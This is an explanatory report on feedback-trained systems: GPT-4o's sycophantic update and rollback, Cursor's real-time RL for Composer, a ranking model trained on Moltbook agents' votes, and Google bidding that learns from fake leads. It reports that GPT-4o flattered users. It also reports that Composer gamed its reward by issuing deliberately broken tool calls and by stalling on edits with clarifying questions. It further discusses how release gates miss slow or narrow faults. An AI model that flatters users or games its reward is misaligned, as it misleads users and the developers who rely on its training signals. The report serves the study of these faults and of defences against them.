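Training favours the candid answer when w is below one third and the flattering answer when w is above it. All the users in this example rate honestly, and each answer's scores stay the same as w changes. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

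OpenAI's standard tests of the update, in mathematics, coding, chat and personality, gave generally good results. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and these users seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive test results, despite the expert testers' unease.

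The A/B test could not have been a fully independent check, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had added to the training. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too. Bots that upvote a certain kind of answer would likewise push the model towards it, and any that were included in the test would then rate the new version as better.

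The release and the repair took less than a week:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday and Sunday, 26 and 27 April | Monitored usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

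The *system prompt* contains instructions that the model receives before each conversation. An operator can change it within minutes because this requires no training, but the parameters stay the same, so the new instructions have to counteract the learned tendency. The rollback replaced the parameters. It took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

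OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing exactly which change was to blame, because it had a previous version that it trusted. But it lost the whole update, including any parts that had worked. A rollback also leaves the logs unchanged, including the ratings users gave the flattering answers over those days. OpenAI did not say whether it kept those ratings out of later training. If it used them, they could push a later model towards flattery too.

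OpenAI blamed its weighting of signals and did not mention bots. If people's sincere ratings caused the fault, removing every bot from the ratings would not have prevented it. An operator who sees a model drift after training on ratings therefore has at least two possible causes to examine, bots and sincere ratings. OpenAI's remedies were mostly changes to testing. It added sycophancy to its release tests, promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B figures look good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

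### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, whereas Cursor can update its coding model, Composer, several times a day. Composer is an AI agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and searches a project's code to carry out a programmer's request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated sessions, which the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. Cursor can simulate the computer well, but finds it much harder to simulate the person giving the instructions, so it also trains Composer on real sessions, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning.

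*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates its Composer model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from sessions with the current version. It converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's parameters, tests the new version and, if the results are good, releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

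Jackson and colleagues do not specify the full reward, but it could include measures like the two Cursor uses to compare versions of its agent. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. They also have a language model read the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. A user who moves on to another feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error report probably was not.

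In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, real-time training increased the persistence of the agent's edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are modest and, like OpenAI's, were measured from users' reactions. The training also relied on those reactions, so the test can miss some of the same problems.

Cursor works this fast because a policy gradient needs records from the model it is improving. Once the parameters change, the old records show how people reacted to a slightly different model. Short cycles keep the mismatch small, but they also make each update depend on a few hours of activity. If bots produced 1% of a month's records, all in the same five hours, and people's activity was evenly spread, the bots would supply 59% of that cycle's batch, compared with 1% of the data if the company trained once on the whole month.

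### Two faults in Composer's reward

Both faults that Jackson and colleagues report came from the reward rather than from bots. They are cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing what the developers wanted.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue a broken call deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Under Tab's simplified numbers, a real attempt with a 10% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = −0.15, while a discarded one receives zero. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

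What happened with the broken calls could also happen with a filter for bots, although Cursor has not reported this. If an operator discards every session that looks automated, and the model can affect how a session looks, training may favour behaviour that gets failed sessions discarded. For instance, a filter that treats very short sessions as automated would reward a model for ending hopeless tasks early. An operator could reduce the risk by classifying accounts on evidence that the model cannot influence, such as how they signed up.

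The second fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

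Jackson and colleagues mention no rollback in either case. They corrected the reward and continued training, so that new sessions would reverse what the model had learned. This makes sense if only the reward was wrong, because every later session then helps correct the model. It may work less well if bots have taught the model a specific falsehood, because later users may never raise that subject. In the MIT-led experiment, 10,000 ordinary examples did little to cancel the effect of 100 poisoned ones, but the researchers mixed the two in one training run and did not test whether clean data could repair a model afterwards.

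### What the release gate can catch

A new Composer checkpoint must pass a set of tests without a significant drop in performance before Cursor deploys it. One of these tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Naman Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives a realistic task with a known solution. The tasks are deliberately vague, like real requests. According to the technical report, the median description has 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines.

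This gate has an advantage over OpenAI's A/B test, because outside users do not decide what counts as a right answer. Bots could distort the rewards in a cycle, but they could not raise the resulting checkpoint's score on tasks that Cursor's engineers had already solved. If the distorted rewards made Composer worse at programming in general, the gate would probably detect the decline.

A narrow fault could pass the gate. For example, code that skips a certificate check runs normally, so testing whether the program works would not reveal the problem. Cursor also grades code quality, which might reveal it, but only if a task happened to involve such a check. A slow decline could also pass if Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the one before. If the gate allows a loss of half a point and each checkpoint loses 0.2, every checkpoint passes, and after 14 of them the model has lost 2.8 points.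 Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older checkpoint would reveal the decline.

Training data can also contaminate the gate. In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, a larger model that it trained jointly with SpaceXAI. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code. It acknowledged that this gave the model an unfair advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, because many of the test's tasks come from that code. The company left the score out of its comparison and said it had removed the data for future models.

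Cursor supplements the gate with measurements on live traffic, which catch changes that an automatic grader scores as correct but programmers find worse. These measurements depend on users' reactions, so bots could distort them. If live reactions improve while the score on fixed tasks falls, the operator has reason to look at who is reacting.

### How far a fault spreads in three days

OpenAI needed about three days from the start of the rollout to conclude that GPT-4o was misbehaving. At Cursor's pace, a fault that went unnoticed for as long would span

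72 hours ÷ 5 hours per checkpoint = 14.4

or about 14 checkpoints. For Tab, whose cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025, the figure would be 36 to 48. OpenAI had one faulty version to withdraw.

Storing that many old checkpoints is feasible. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so a copy takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. An operator can find the last good checkpoint quickly by testing the middle one, discarding the half that cannot contain the start of the fault, and repeating. With 14 candidates this takes at most four tests, if the test reliably detects the fault. A gradual drift may have no clear starting point.

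The greater difficulty is that the checkpoints depend on one another, because users' reactions to Composer's current checkpoint train the next one. If on Monday morning bots teach the model to ask too many questions, that afternoon's users respond to a model that does so. If the operator goes back to Monday's last good checkpoint three days later, it loses what the model has since learned from real users. The operator cannot simply reuse those users' records, because most of them are reactions to models that are no longer in service. This also complicates replay, in which the operator repeats the training without the unwanted records.

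### Automated sessions at Cursor

Cursor's users include programs as well as people. In March 2026 the company introduced Automations, which start coding agents in response to events such as new code, a Slack message or a timer, without anyone having to type a request (Gülen, 2026). If the company trained on these sessions as though a person had supervised them, its usual signals could mislead it. An edit that nobody had looked at would count as kept because it stayed in the project, and the absence of complaints would look like satisfaction. A script that automatically sent every error report back to the agent would look like a very dissatisfied user.

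Cursor can probably separate at least some of these sessions. Its usage statistics for June 2026 include a category called "human cloud agents", which suggests that it records whether a person started the agent. It is unknown whether Cursor uses this information in training. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, prompts and editing actions may become training data if a customer turns off Privacy Mode. The policy also mentions classifiers that look for violations of usage rules, but these could miss automated sessions that follow the rules.

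Neither OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update nor Jackson and colleagues' account of real-time training describes any filtering of bots. Cursor's later publications come closest in *Introducing Grok 4.6* (August 2026), which describes models checking training examples and removing problematic ones. Another model had written those examples, so this was quality control of synthetic data.

The later publications also leave it unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. According to the article, these tasks led to further reward hacking, which Cursor found with monitoring tools. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from records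 of how programmers work with agents. But Cursor's announcements of Grok 4.5 and 4.6 describe reinforcement learning in constructed environments and do not mention training on live sessions.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, since the user would judge a finished piece of work. Each false judgement would also carry more weight. An operator could guard against this by counting an edit as kept only after a person has opened or reviewed the file, but a browsing agent that opens files on someone's behalf would also meet this condition.

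## Moltbook: a ranking model trained on the votes of AI agents

Neither OpenAI nor Cursor has published how automated users affected its models. The closest measurement comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. A team led from the University of Passau in Germany trained a simple ranking model on those votes, and the model became less accurate as accounts with weaker credentials supplied more of the data.

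### How agents use Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with thousands of topic forums where users post and upvote. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer. The owner sends the agent a sign-up link, then verifies the account by email and a post on X. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

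This checklist affects how agents vote. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a 40-day study of the platform, found that agents ignored Moltbook's general advice to upvote good posts until the platform made this an explicit step in the checklist. One edit by the platform can therefore change the voting of thousands of accounts at once. The study also found that, of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% received no upvote and only 1,084 received a downvote.

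In February, Fortune (2026) reported that some users appeared to be humans posing as AIs. This was easy in the site's first few days because a misconfigured database let anyone take an agent's access key and post under its name, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The platform went offline, fixed the fault and reset all the keys.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and Moltbook's founders joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. The site is still running. On 1 October it listed 2.92 million registered agents, only 214,000 of them verified and linked to a person, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts between June and September, whereas the ten most active accounts wrote 6% in the early viral phase.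 The research on Moltbook's votes dates from that early phase.

### Position-based click models

People click more on the top of a list, partly because they look there more. A *position-based click model* tries to separate the two causes:

P(click) = P(the reader sees that position) × appeal of the item

If the operator knows how often readers see each position, it can estimate an item's appeal by dividing its clicks by the number of readers who probably saw it. The same calculation can use upvotes instead of clicks.

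Suppose 1,000 people open a page, and 80% of them see the top post and 20% see the fifth. The table shows what happens when 50 agents also open the page and upvote everything on it.

| | Top post | Fifth post |
|---|---|---|
| True appeal to people | 30% | 20% |
| Votes from 1,000 people | 240 | 40 |
| Estimated appeal | 240 ÷ 800 = 30% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
| Votes after 50 agents upvote both | 290 | 90 |
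| New estimated appeal | 290 ÷ 840 = 35% | 90 ÷ 210 = 43% |

The agents gave both posts the same number of votes, but the worse post now ranks higher. The model assumes that only 10 of the 50 agents saw the fifth post, so it treats 50 votes there as a sign of strong preference. Even a crawler that opens every page equally often can therefore reverse the ranking when an operator corrects for position.

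The order would have stayed the same if the agents had overlooked low posts as often as people do. They would then have added 40 votes to the top post and 10 to the fifth, giving estimates of 33% and 24%. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) proves a general version of this. It assumes that users click on a relevant result they have seen with probability ε₊ and on an irrelevant one with probability ε₋. As long as ε₊ is larger and both are the same at every position in the list, the wrong clicks do not prevent the system from finding the best ranking, given enough data.

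Agents do respond to an item's position in a list, though not necessarily as people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose four songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Also sorting the list by those counts moved recommendations further from what agents chose independently for 12 of the 13 language models tested. The researchers mentioned the sorting in the prompt, so position may not explain the whole effect.

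The counts mattered even when the list was in random order. In that case, agents' recommendations differed from their independent choices about nine times as much as people's downloads differed from theirs in an older experiment of the same design. The comparison is rough because the people could listen to the songs, while the agents only read lyrics. But if agents copy one another to anything like this extent, correcting for position is not enough, because a post that gets a few lucky early votes attracts more, and the click model treats all of them as evidence of appeal.

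### The experiment with agents' votes

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents in 4,257 forums. The data cover Moltbook's first 12 days and about half of everything posted in that time. The researchers gave each agent a score based on five account signals:

- a verified email address (25% of the score)
- a cryptographic link to an outside account belonging to the owner (25%)
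- karma, a reputation score like Reddit's (20%)
- the ratio of followers to accounts followed (15%)
- the ratio of comments to posts (15%)

The researchers called the top 40% of agents high-validation and the bottom 40% low-validation, with about 18,750 agents in each group. They then trained a position-based click model on upvotes, starting with data from high-validation agents and gradually replacing it with data from low-validation ones.

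They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For upvotes, this is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen item that received an upvote higher than one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model's AUC was 0.640 at the start, began to fall as soon as the training data included any low-validation agents, and was 0.586 when they supplied half the data.

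Zerhoudi and colleagues describe this as a loss of 8.5%. Since guessing already gives 0.5, it is also a loss of 39% of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers attribute the modest baseline to upvotes being noisier than clicks on search results.

### What could explain the fall

Both groups consisted of agents, even the accounts with a verified email address and a linked owner. The experiment therefore compares agents with better and worse credentials, not people with bots. Nobody knows whether human votes would have produced a better model than the high-validation agents' votes did.

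A study of language models shows why the effects of training on agents' data should be compared with those of training on human data. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach and Beltoft (2026) trained an open 14-billion-parameter model on Moltbook posts and comments, and its truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.187. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score by a comparable amount, so the drop does not show that agents' writing is especially harmful.

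The click-model experiment also lacks a control for the amount of good data. Replacing half of the high-validation data both adds doubtful records and removes half of the better ones. The researchers do not report training a model on the remaining high-validation data alone, which would separate the two effects.

It is also unclear whose behaviour the groups represent. The researchers gathered public posts, comments and profiles, and do not mention any record of which agent cast which vote. The low-validation agents in the training data may therefore be the agents that wrote the posts rather than those that voted on them. If so, the result shows that votes on weaker accounts' posts are harder to learn from, not that weaker accounts vote badly. Using karma adds another problem, because a reputation score like Reddit's depends on the votes an account receives, so the grouping partly reflects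 what the model has to predict.

A position-based model also requires the position at which an agent saw each post. Li and colleagues, who tested forum recommendations on Moltbook, found no feasible way to log what an agent had been shown. Without such a log, researchers outside the company can only guess the position.

The experiment is still useful evidence that credentials carry some information about the quality of training data, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm a given share of agents would do on an ordinary website.

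### Whose decision was a post?

Zerhoudi and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, which they call the *agent attribution problem*. A click model treats a vote as evidence of what the voter wants. But an agent's owner may have dictated its action in a private instruction, and the researchers conjecture that nobody can tell from the outside whether the agent or its owner chose it.

The researchers assign each post a hidden value z, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a person directed it. An observer sees the post's text, time, forum, votes and replies. Any post that an agent wrote by itself could also have come from an instruction, such as "write about this topic, in this forum's style, at about three o'clock". Both values of z therefore fit everything the observer can see, and the researchers conclude that no individual post can be classified. They regard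 this as a limit that better detectors cannot overcome.

Although the argument rules out certainty, a good estimate may still be possible. Even if an instruction could have produced a post, it may be very unlikely that anyone gave it. Suppose that owners dictated 500 of 1,000 posts, and that 20% of the dictated posts advertise a cryptocurrency, compared with 2% of the others. Then 100 dictated posts and 10 autonomous ones are advertisements, so the chance that a person dictated any one of them is 100 in 110, or about 91%. An operator can use that number to decide how much weight to give a record.

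In statistics, a quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same distribution of data. To establish this for z, Zerhoudi and colleagues would have to show that owners imitate autonomous agents so well that dictated posts as a whole look no different from the rest. Showing that any single post could have come from either source is not enough.

The argument is stronger as a practical objection. The 20% and 2% in the example are invented, and measuring the real figures requires posts of known origin, which outsiders have very few of. A platform could get some by running its own agents under known instructions or by requiring owners to disclose the instructions they give, and the researchers accept that disclosure could partly solve the problem. But an owner who wants to stay hidden can copy the habits of autonomous agents, which brings the two percentages closer.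 If they became equal, the estimate would return to 50%, the share of dictated posts overall.

Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception, for fast reactions. If an agent comments on an earthquake ten seconds after it happens, its owner cannot have had time to write an instruction about it. The owner could still have told the agent earlier to comment on every earthquake, so a fast reaction rules out only an instruction written for that event. A slow reaction doesn't show whether the owner gave an instruction.

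### An attempt to estimate autonomy from timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to estimate which accounts were autonomous. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who steps in should make them less even. Li measured this variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25.

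Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by people (scores above 1). The remaining 29.9% fell in between. The method could not classify the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts.

The attribution argument seems to rule out estimates like these, and nobody knows how accurate they are, because Li had no accounts whose true status was known. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the characteristics of the owner's account, showed no significant association with the timing. Li therefore relied mainly on the shutdown after the security breach, but the paper is inconsistent about what happened next. Li reports in one passage that irregular accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but in another explains a high autonomous rate after the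 restart by saying that scheduled agents resumed before people did.

Regular timing is also weak evidence of autonomy in Zerhoudi and colleagues' sense, because a person can write a hundred advertisements and schedule one every four hours. Exame found three accounts posting very regularly, about every three minutes, and took this as a strong sign of automatic scheduling, but not as proof that the software had chosen what to write.

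For many learning systems, who made the decision may matter less than the argument suggests. If a person tells an agent to buy printer paper, the hidden instruction is the demand that a shop wants to learn about. If an agent upvotes everything because its checklist includes voting, its votes are weak evidence about the posts, even if no person dictated them. The operator of a ranking system needs to know whether a vote depends on the quality of the post, and can study that without settling who made the decision.

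### What groups of accounts still reveal

Averages over many accounts are easier to establish than the origin of one post. Low-validation agents were active in 1.15 forums on average and high-validation agents in 2.31. The rate of one-off participation was 52% in the low-validation group and 18% in the other. Zerhoudi and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. For a proportion measured over n independent agents, the probability of an error larger than t is at most

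2 exp(−2nt²)

With 18,750 agents, the error is below one percentage point at least 95% of the time.

That precision depends on the agents being independent, and one owner can run many of them. Li cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time, an average of 88 agents per account. In the extreme case where all 88 behave identically, 18,750 agents provide only as much information as 213 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about nine percentage points. A gap as large as 52% against 18% would still exceed that margin, but many smaller differences would not.

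An operator can use such differences to decide which accounts to learn from, for example by giving less weight to groups whose votes predict little. It can do this without labelling any particular account a bot. This works as long as the signals are hard to fake, but a script can easily get a verified email address, and accounts can raise their karma by upvoting one another.

Timing can also reveal that several accounts share a controller. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the collected comments, nearly all on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied than those of a typical account, so a filter for repeated text could have missed them.

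Agents' votes can be informative when taken together, at least about agents. Li and colleagues repeated their test of forum recommendations after weighting each agent's activity by the karma it had earned. Their best method suggests forums that share members with those an agent already uses. Without the weighting, its top ten suggestions contained 2.4% of the new forums that agents went on to use, and with the weighting they contained 5.6%. For a method that simply suggests popular forums, the figure rose from 2.3% to 5.3%. A method that learned a profile of each agent hardly improved. Such votes help a platform that wants to serve agents, but on a site for people they would train the system on agents' behaviour.

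### Ranking systems with both people and agents

Moltbook's data come only from agents, so no study of it can show what happens when a ranking system learns from people and agents together. Li and colleagues predict harm on mixed platforms, but they infer it from this agent-only data. Later research has not yet answered the question. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) comes close for search engines. It provides a data set for studying systems that receive queries from agents, or from agents and people together, and reports several differences between agents' queries and people's. But it does not measure how a search engine changes after learning from agents.

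Abdollahpouri and colleagues suggest designing recommenders for two audiences, with pages for people to browse and structured data for agents to act on. If agents used the structured data, the operator could also record their activity separately. If an agent browsed the ordinary pages, its clicks would still be mixed with other users' clicks unless the site could recognise it, for instance by how it scrolls and types.

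An operator with a log of clicks known to come from people could run the missing experiment. The operator would add agents' records to the log in growing amounts, retrain the ranking model each time and test every version on human clicks held out of training. Adding agents' records, rather than replacing human ones with them, would keep the amount of human data constant, so any loss of accuracy would come from the agents' data.

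## Google Ads: automated bidding that learns from fake clicks and leads

An advertiser usually finds out whether an enquiry was real, unlike the researchers studying Moltbook, who could not check what a vote meant. A salesperson eventually phones the number on the form and, if the enquiry was fake, reaches nobody. By then the advertiser's bidding software may already have counted the enquiry as a success and started paying more for similar visitors.

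Each time someone searches, Google holds an auction to decide which ads appear and in what order. It also auctions space on other companies' websites and apps. Smart Bidding is its set of automated strategies for bidding in these auctions. By spring 2021, more than 80% of Google's advertisers were using some form of automated bidding, according to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*.

### How Smart Bidding sets a bid

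A *conversion* is an action an advertiser wants visitors to take, such as buying something, signing up or sending an enquiry. Marketers call an enquiry from a possible customer a *lead*. Code on the advertiser's website, called a tag, sends Google a record of each conversion, and Google credits the conversion to the ad the visitor clicked.

In each auction, Smart Bidding predicts how likely a click is to end in a conversion. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists the signals behind this prediction, including the visitor's device, location, browser and operating system, the time of day, the words of the search and, for display ads, the website where the ad would appear. The system then uses the prediction and the advertiser's goal to set a bid. Under one common strategy, target cost per action, the advertiser sets the average price it is willing to pay for a conversion.

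Google does not give an exact formula. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), a theoretical study of such systems, assumes that a conversion is worth exactly its target cost to the advertiser. On that assumption, the value of a click is

predicted conversion rate × target cost per conversion

If 4% of clicks lead to an enquiry and the advertiser will pay $50 for one, a click is worth $2.

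Smart Bidding trains continuously on new data. It gives recent records more weight, while allowing for customers who take days or weeks to decide. It also pools an advertiser's records by search query, so a campaign with little data, such as a new one, can use earlier campaigns' records of the same search. However, this means a fake lead in one campaign could also affect bids in another.

### How a fake lead raises bids

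For example, a roofing company might advertise on a home-improvement site and a quiz site, with a target of $50 per enquiry. A bot clicks the company's ad on the quiz site, then submits the enquiry form on the company's page under an invented name. The tag reports a conversion, and Google links it to the click. Training then raises the predicted conversion rate for clicks with similar signals, in this case clicks from the quiz site.

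The table gives an example with invented round numbers. After the first 1,000 clicks from the quiz site, bots add another 100 clicks and submit 45 forms.

| | Home-improvement site | Quiz site, people only | Quiz site, people and bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Enquiries | 40 | 10 | 55 |
| Conversion rate | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Value of a click | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

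The company now bids more on the quiz site than on the site that sends it four times as many customers. If it pays its full bid for another 1,100 clicks like these, it spends $2,750 and receives 55 enquiries at $50 each, which is its target. Only ten of them are real, so each real enquiry costs $275. Across both sites, bots made about 5% of the clicks in the table but submitted 47% of the enquiries.

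Bids on the home-improvement site could rise as well. When the bots first arrive, the company is still paying $2 and $0.50 a click, so its 95 enquiries cost $2,550, or about $27 each. Google says that when conversions cost less than the target, Smart Bidding may raise bids to win conversions that cost more, until the average reaches the target. The fake leads lower the whole campaign's measured cost per enquiry, so the system can bid more everywhere.

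Bots that click without filling in the form have the opposite effect. If 250 of them clicked the ad on the home-improvement site, its conversion rate would fall from 4% to 3.2% and the value of a click from $2 to $1.60. The company would pay for the bots' clicks and then lose some auctions for real customers.

Website owners earn money from the ads on their sites, which gives them a financial reason to send bots to those ads. If the bots also fill in forms, advertisers' software may bid more for the site's ad space. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes networks of infected home computers whose controllers sell the traffic to website owners. Clicks from these computers arrive from many addresses and regions, like those of real visitors.

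Public evidence of how fake leads affect bids is mostly anecdotal. In a 2024 talk, *Click Fraud and Fake Leads*, the Google Ads specialist Igor Ivitskiy described a campaign that produced 22,000 registrations at half the planned cost, all of which the sales team found worthless. The advertiser had spent $180,000 in ten days, about $8 per registration, and recovered $800 after months of discussion with Google. Ivitskiy argued that fake leads train the bidding system to find more of the same. That fits how Smart Bidding works, but one story without bid records can't show how much of the loss came from the system's learning and how much from bots that would have clicked anyway.

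People can mislead the system in the same way. Search Engine Journal's *Your Google Ads Account Is Hitting Its Targets* warns that a campaign trained on form submissions learns to find people who fill in forms, whether or not they buy anything.

### What Google filters out

Google filters for *invalid traffic*, which its *About invalid traffic* defines as traffic that doesn't represent genuine interest in the advertiser's business. This includes bots, accidental clicks and competitors who click an ad by hand to waste its owner's money. An AI agent's clicks might not count as invalid. In AdExchanger's *Google Will Now Tell You Exactly How Much It’s Crediting You*, a Google spokesperson says the company analyses all traffic, "including agentic activity", for genuine interest.

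The distinction will matter more as agents click more ads. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), a study of AI agents on a copy of a newspaper's website, builds on an earlier finding that agents engage with ads whenever this serves their task. If a homeowner asks an agent to collect three roofing quotes, all three companies receive an enquiry about a real job. Google has not explained how it would distinguish this agent from one that only gathers prices.

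Automatic filters and machine-learning systems check traffic as it arrives or shortly afterwards, and specialists investigate suspicious cases by hand. If Google identifies a click as invalid before the monthly billing period ends, it removes the click from the bill and the campaign figures and returns the money to the campaign's budget. If it identifies the click later, it issues a credit "where appropriate and possible".

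Advertisers can also ask Google to investigate the past 60 days, supplying server logs and the identifiers that Google attaches to clicks. Google may then grant a credit, but it won't reveal which clicks it judged invalid, because that could help fraudsters avoid detection. The advertiser therefore cannot use Google's findings to clean its own customer records.

Google reports progress without saying how much fraud remains. It told AdExchanger that it had served 40% fewer ads to invalid traffic in 2024 than in 2023. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Invalid Traffic (IVT) Overview Card* (2026) quotes Google's Keerat Sharma, who wrote in November 2026 that the company had reduced advertisers' exposure to invalid leads by an average of 30% so far that year. Sharma was announcing a new display that shows advertisers how much money the filters saved them and how much Google credited later,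 but it cannot show fraud that Google failed to detect.

Stricter filtering would also have drawbacks. George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model, built by Min Chen, Abhishek Ray and Subodha Kumar, of advertisers, publishers and the advertising networks between them. Networks share the income from fraudulent clicks, so they have less incentive to remove those clicks. But tighter detection also penalises honest publishers by mistake, and the best of them may leave. Under some conditions in the model, it is therefore better to combine strict detection with higher payments to publishers. In a learning system, the same mistakes would also remove real customers from the training data.

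### Corrected bills and uncorrected data

The filters run after Google serves the ad, so they cannot keep a bot off the advertiser's website. Google acknowledges that a bot can still submit a form there even if Google has identified its click as invalid. Google removes "some" invalid conversions, sometimes after they have appeared in the advertiser's account.

Later credits do not change the main campaign figures either, because Google freezes these at the end of each month to match the invoice. Advertisers can see corrected figures in a separate report for search ads and Performance Max, which runs ads across all of Google's channels. Google's *About the Invalid Activity Credit Report* lists ten columns for this report, including adjusted clicks, cost and conversion rate, but not an adjusted number of conversions.

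This omission could make a contaminated campaign look better after the correction. Suppose Google credits the roofing company for the 100 bot clicks at $2.50 each, but the 45 fake enquiries remain in the count. The adjusted cost is $2,500 for 1,000 clicks and 55 enquiries. The conversion rate rises from 5% to 5.5%, and the cost per enquiry falls from $50 to about $45. With only the 10 real enquiries counted, the conversion rate is 1% and the cost per enquiry is $250.

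Google describes how credits affect bills and reports, but not whether Smart Bidding also stops using the credited clicks, so an advertiser cannot assume that a refund has undone what the system learned. Reports and bidding data can differ under Google's rules for hotel ads. According to Google's *About conversion adjustments*, hotels have 55 days to correct their conversion records, but automated bidding ignores any correction made more than seven days after Google first recorded the conversion.

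### How much advertising traffic is fake

Estimates of bot clicks and ad fraud vary widely. *Quantifying Online Advertising Fraud* (Neal and Kouwenhoven, January 2015) attributed between 88% and 98% of ad clicks to bots, based on a seven-day test of ads on Google, Yahoo, LinkedIn and Facebook. Neal and Kouwenhoven worked for the company Oxford BioChronometrics. George Mason University's article puts fraud at more than 20% of global advertising spending but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Lunio, which sells protection against invalid clicks, found that 8.51% of the paid clicks it analysed were invalid, a figure that includes accidental clicks.

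At the other end, Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), produced for the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, put the loss to invalid traffic at 0.1% of spending in the second quarter of 2026. The figure comes from records of individual ad displays, which are better evidence than a survey or a forecast. But the benchmark covers ads that software buys on websites, mobile devices and internet-connected televisions, and televisions accounted for 41.6% of the spending. It does not cover Google's search ads, and participating advertisers may be more careful than most.

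The benchmark also misses any invalid traffic that nobody has detected. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* tested detection with records from three web crawlers run for purposes such as research and security, so every ad in those records had gone to a bot. Advertising companies, including Google, had served ads to these crawlers for years, even though some openly identified themselves as bots. A tool from the verification company Integral Ad Science classified declared bots as human in 17% of page views and undeclared ones in 77%.

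Adalytics cautions that its study does not measure how common bots are. Still, if the detectors behind the 0.1% figure missed 77% of invalid traffic, the true loss would be about 0.4%, which is too little to explain the gap between 0.1% and 20%. Different definitions of fraud and differences in which ads each estimate covers probably explain more of the gap, though detectors may miss well-disguised bots even more often than they miss crawlers.

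None of these estimates gives the share of fake leads, which matters most to a system that learns from leads.

### Training on conversions that are harder to fake

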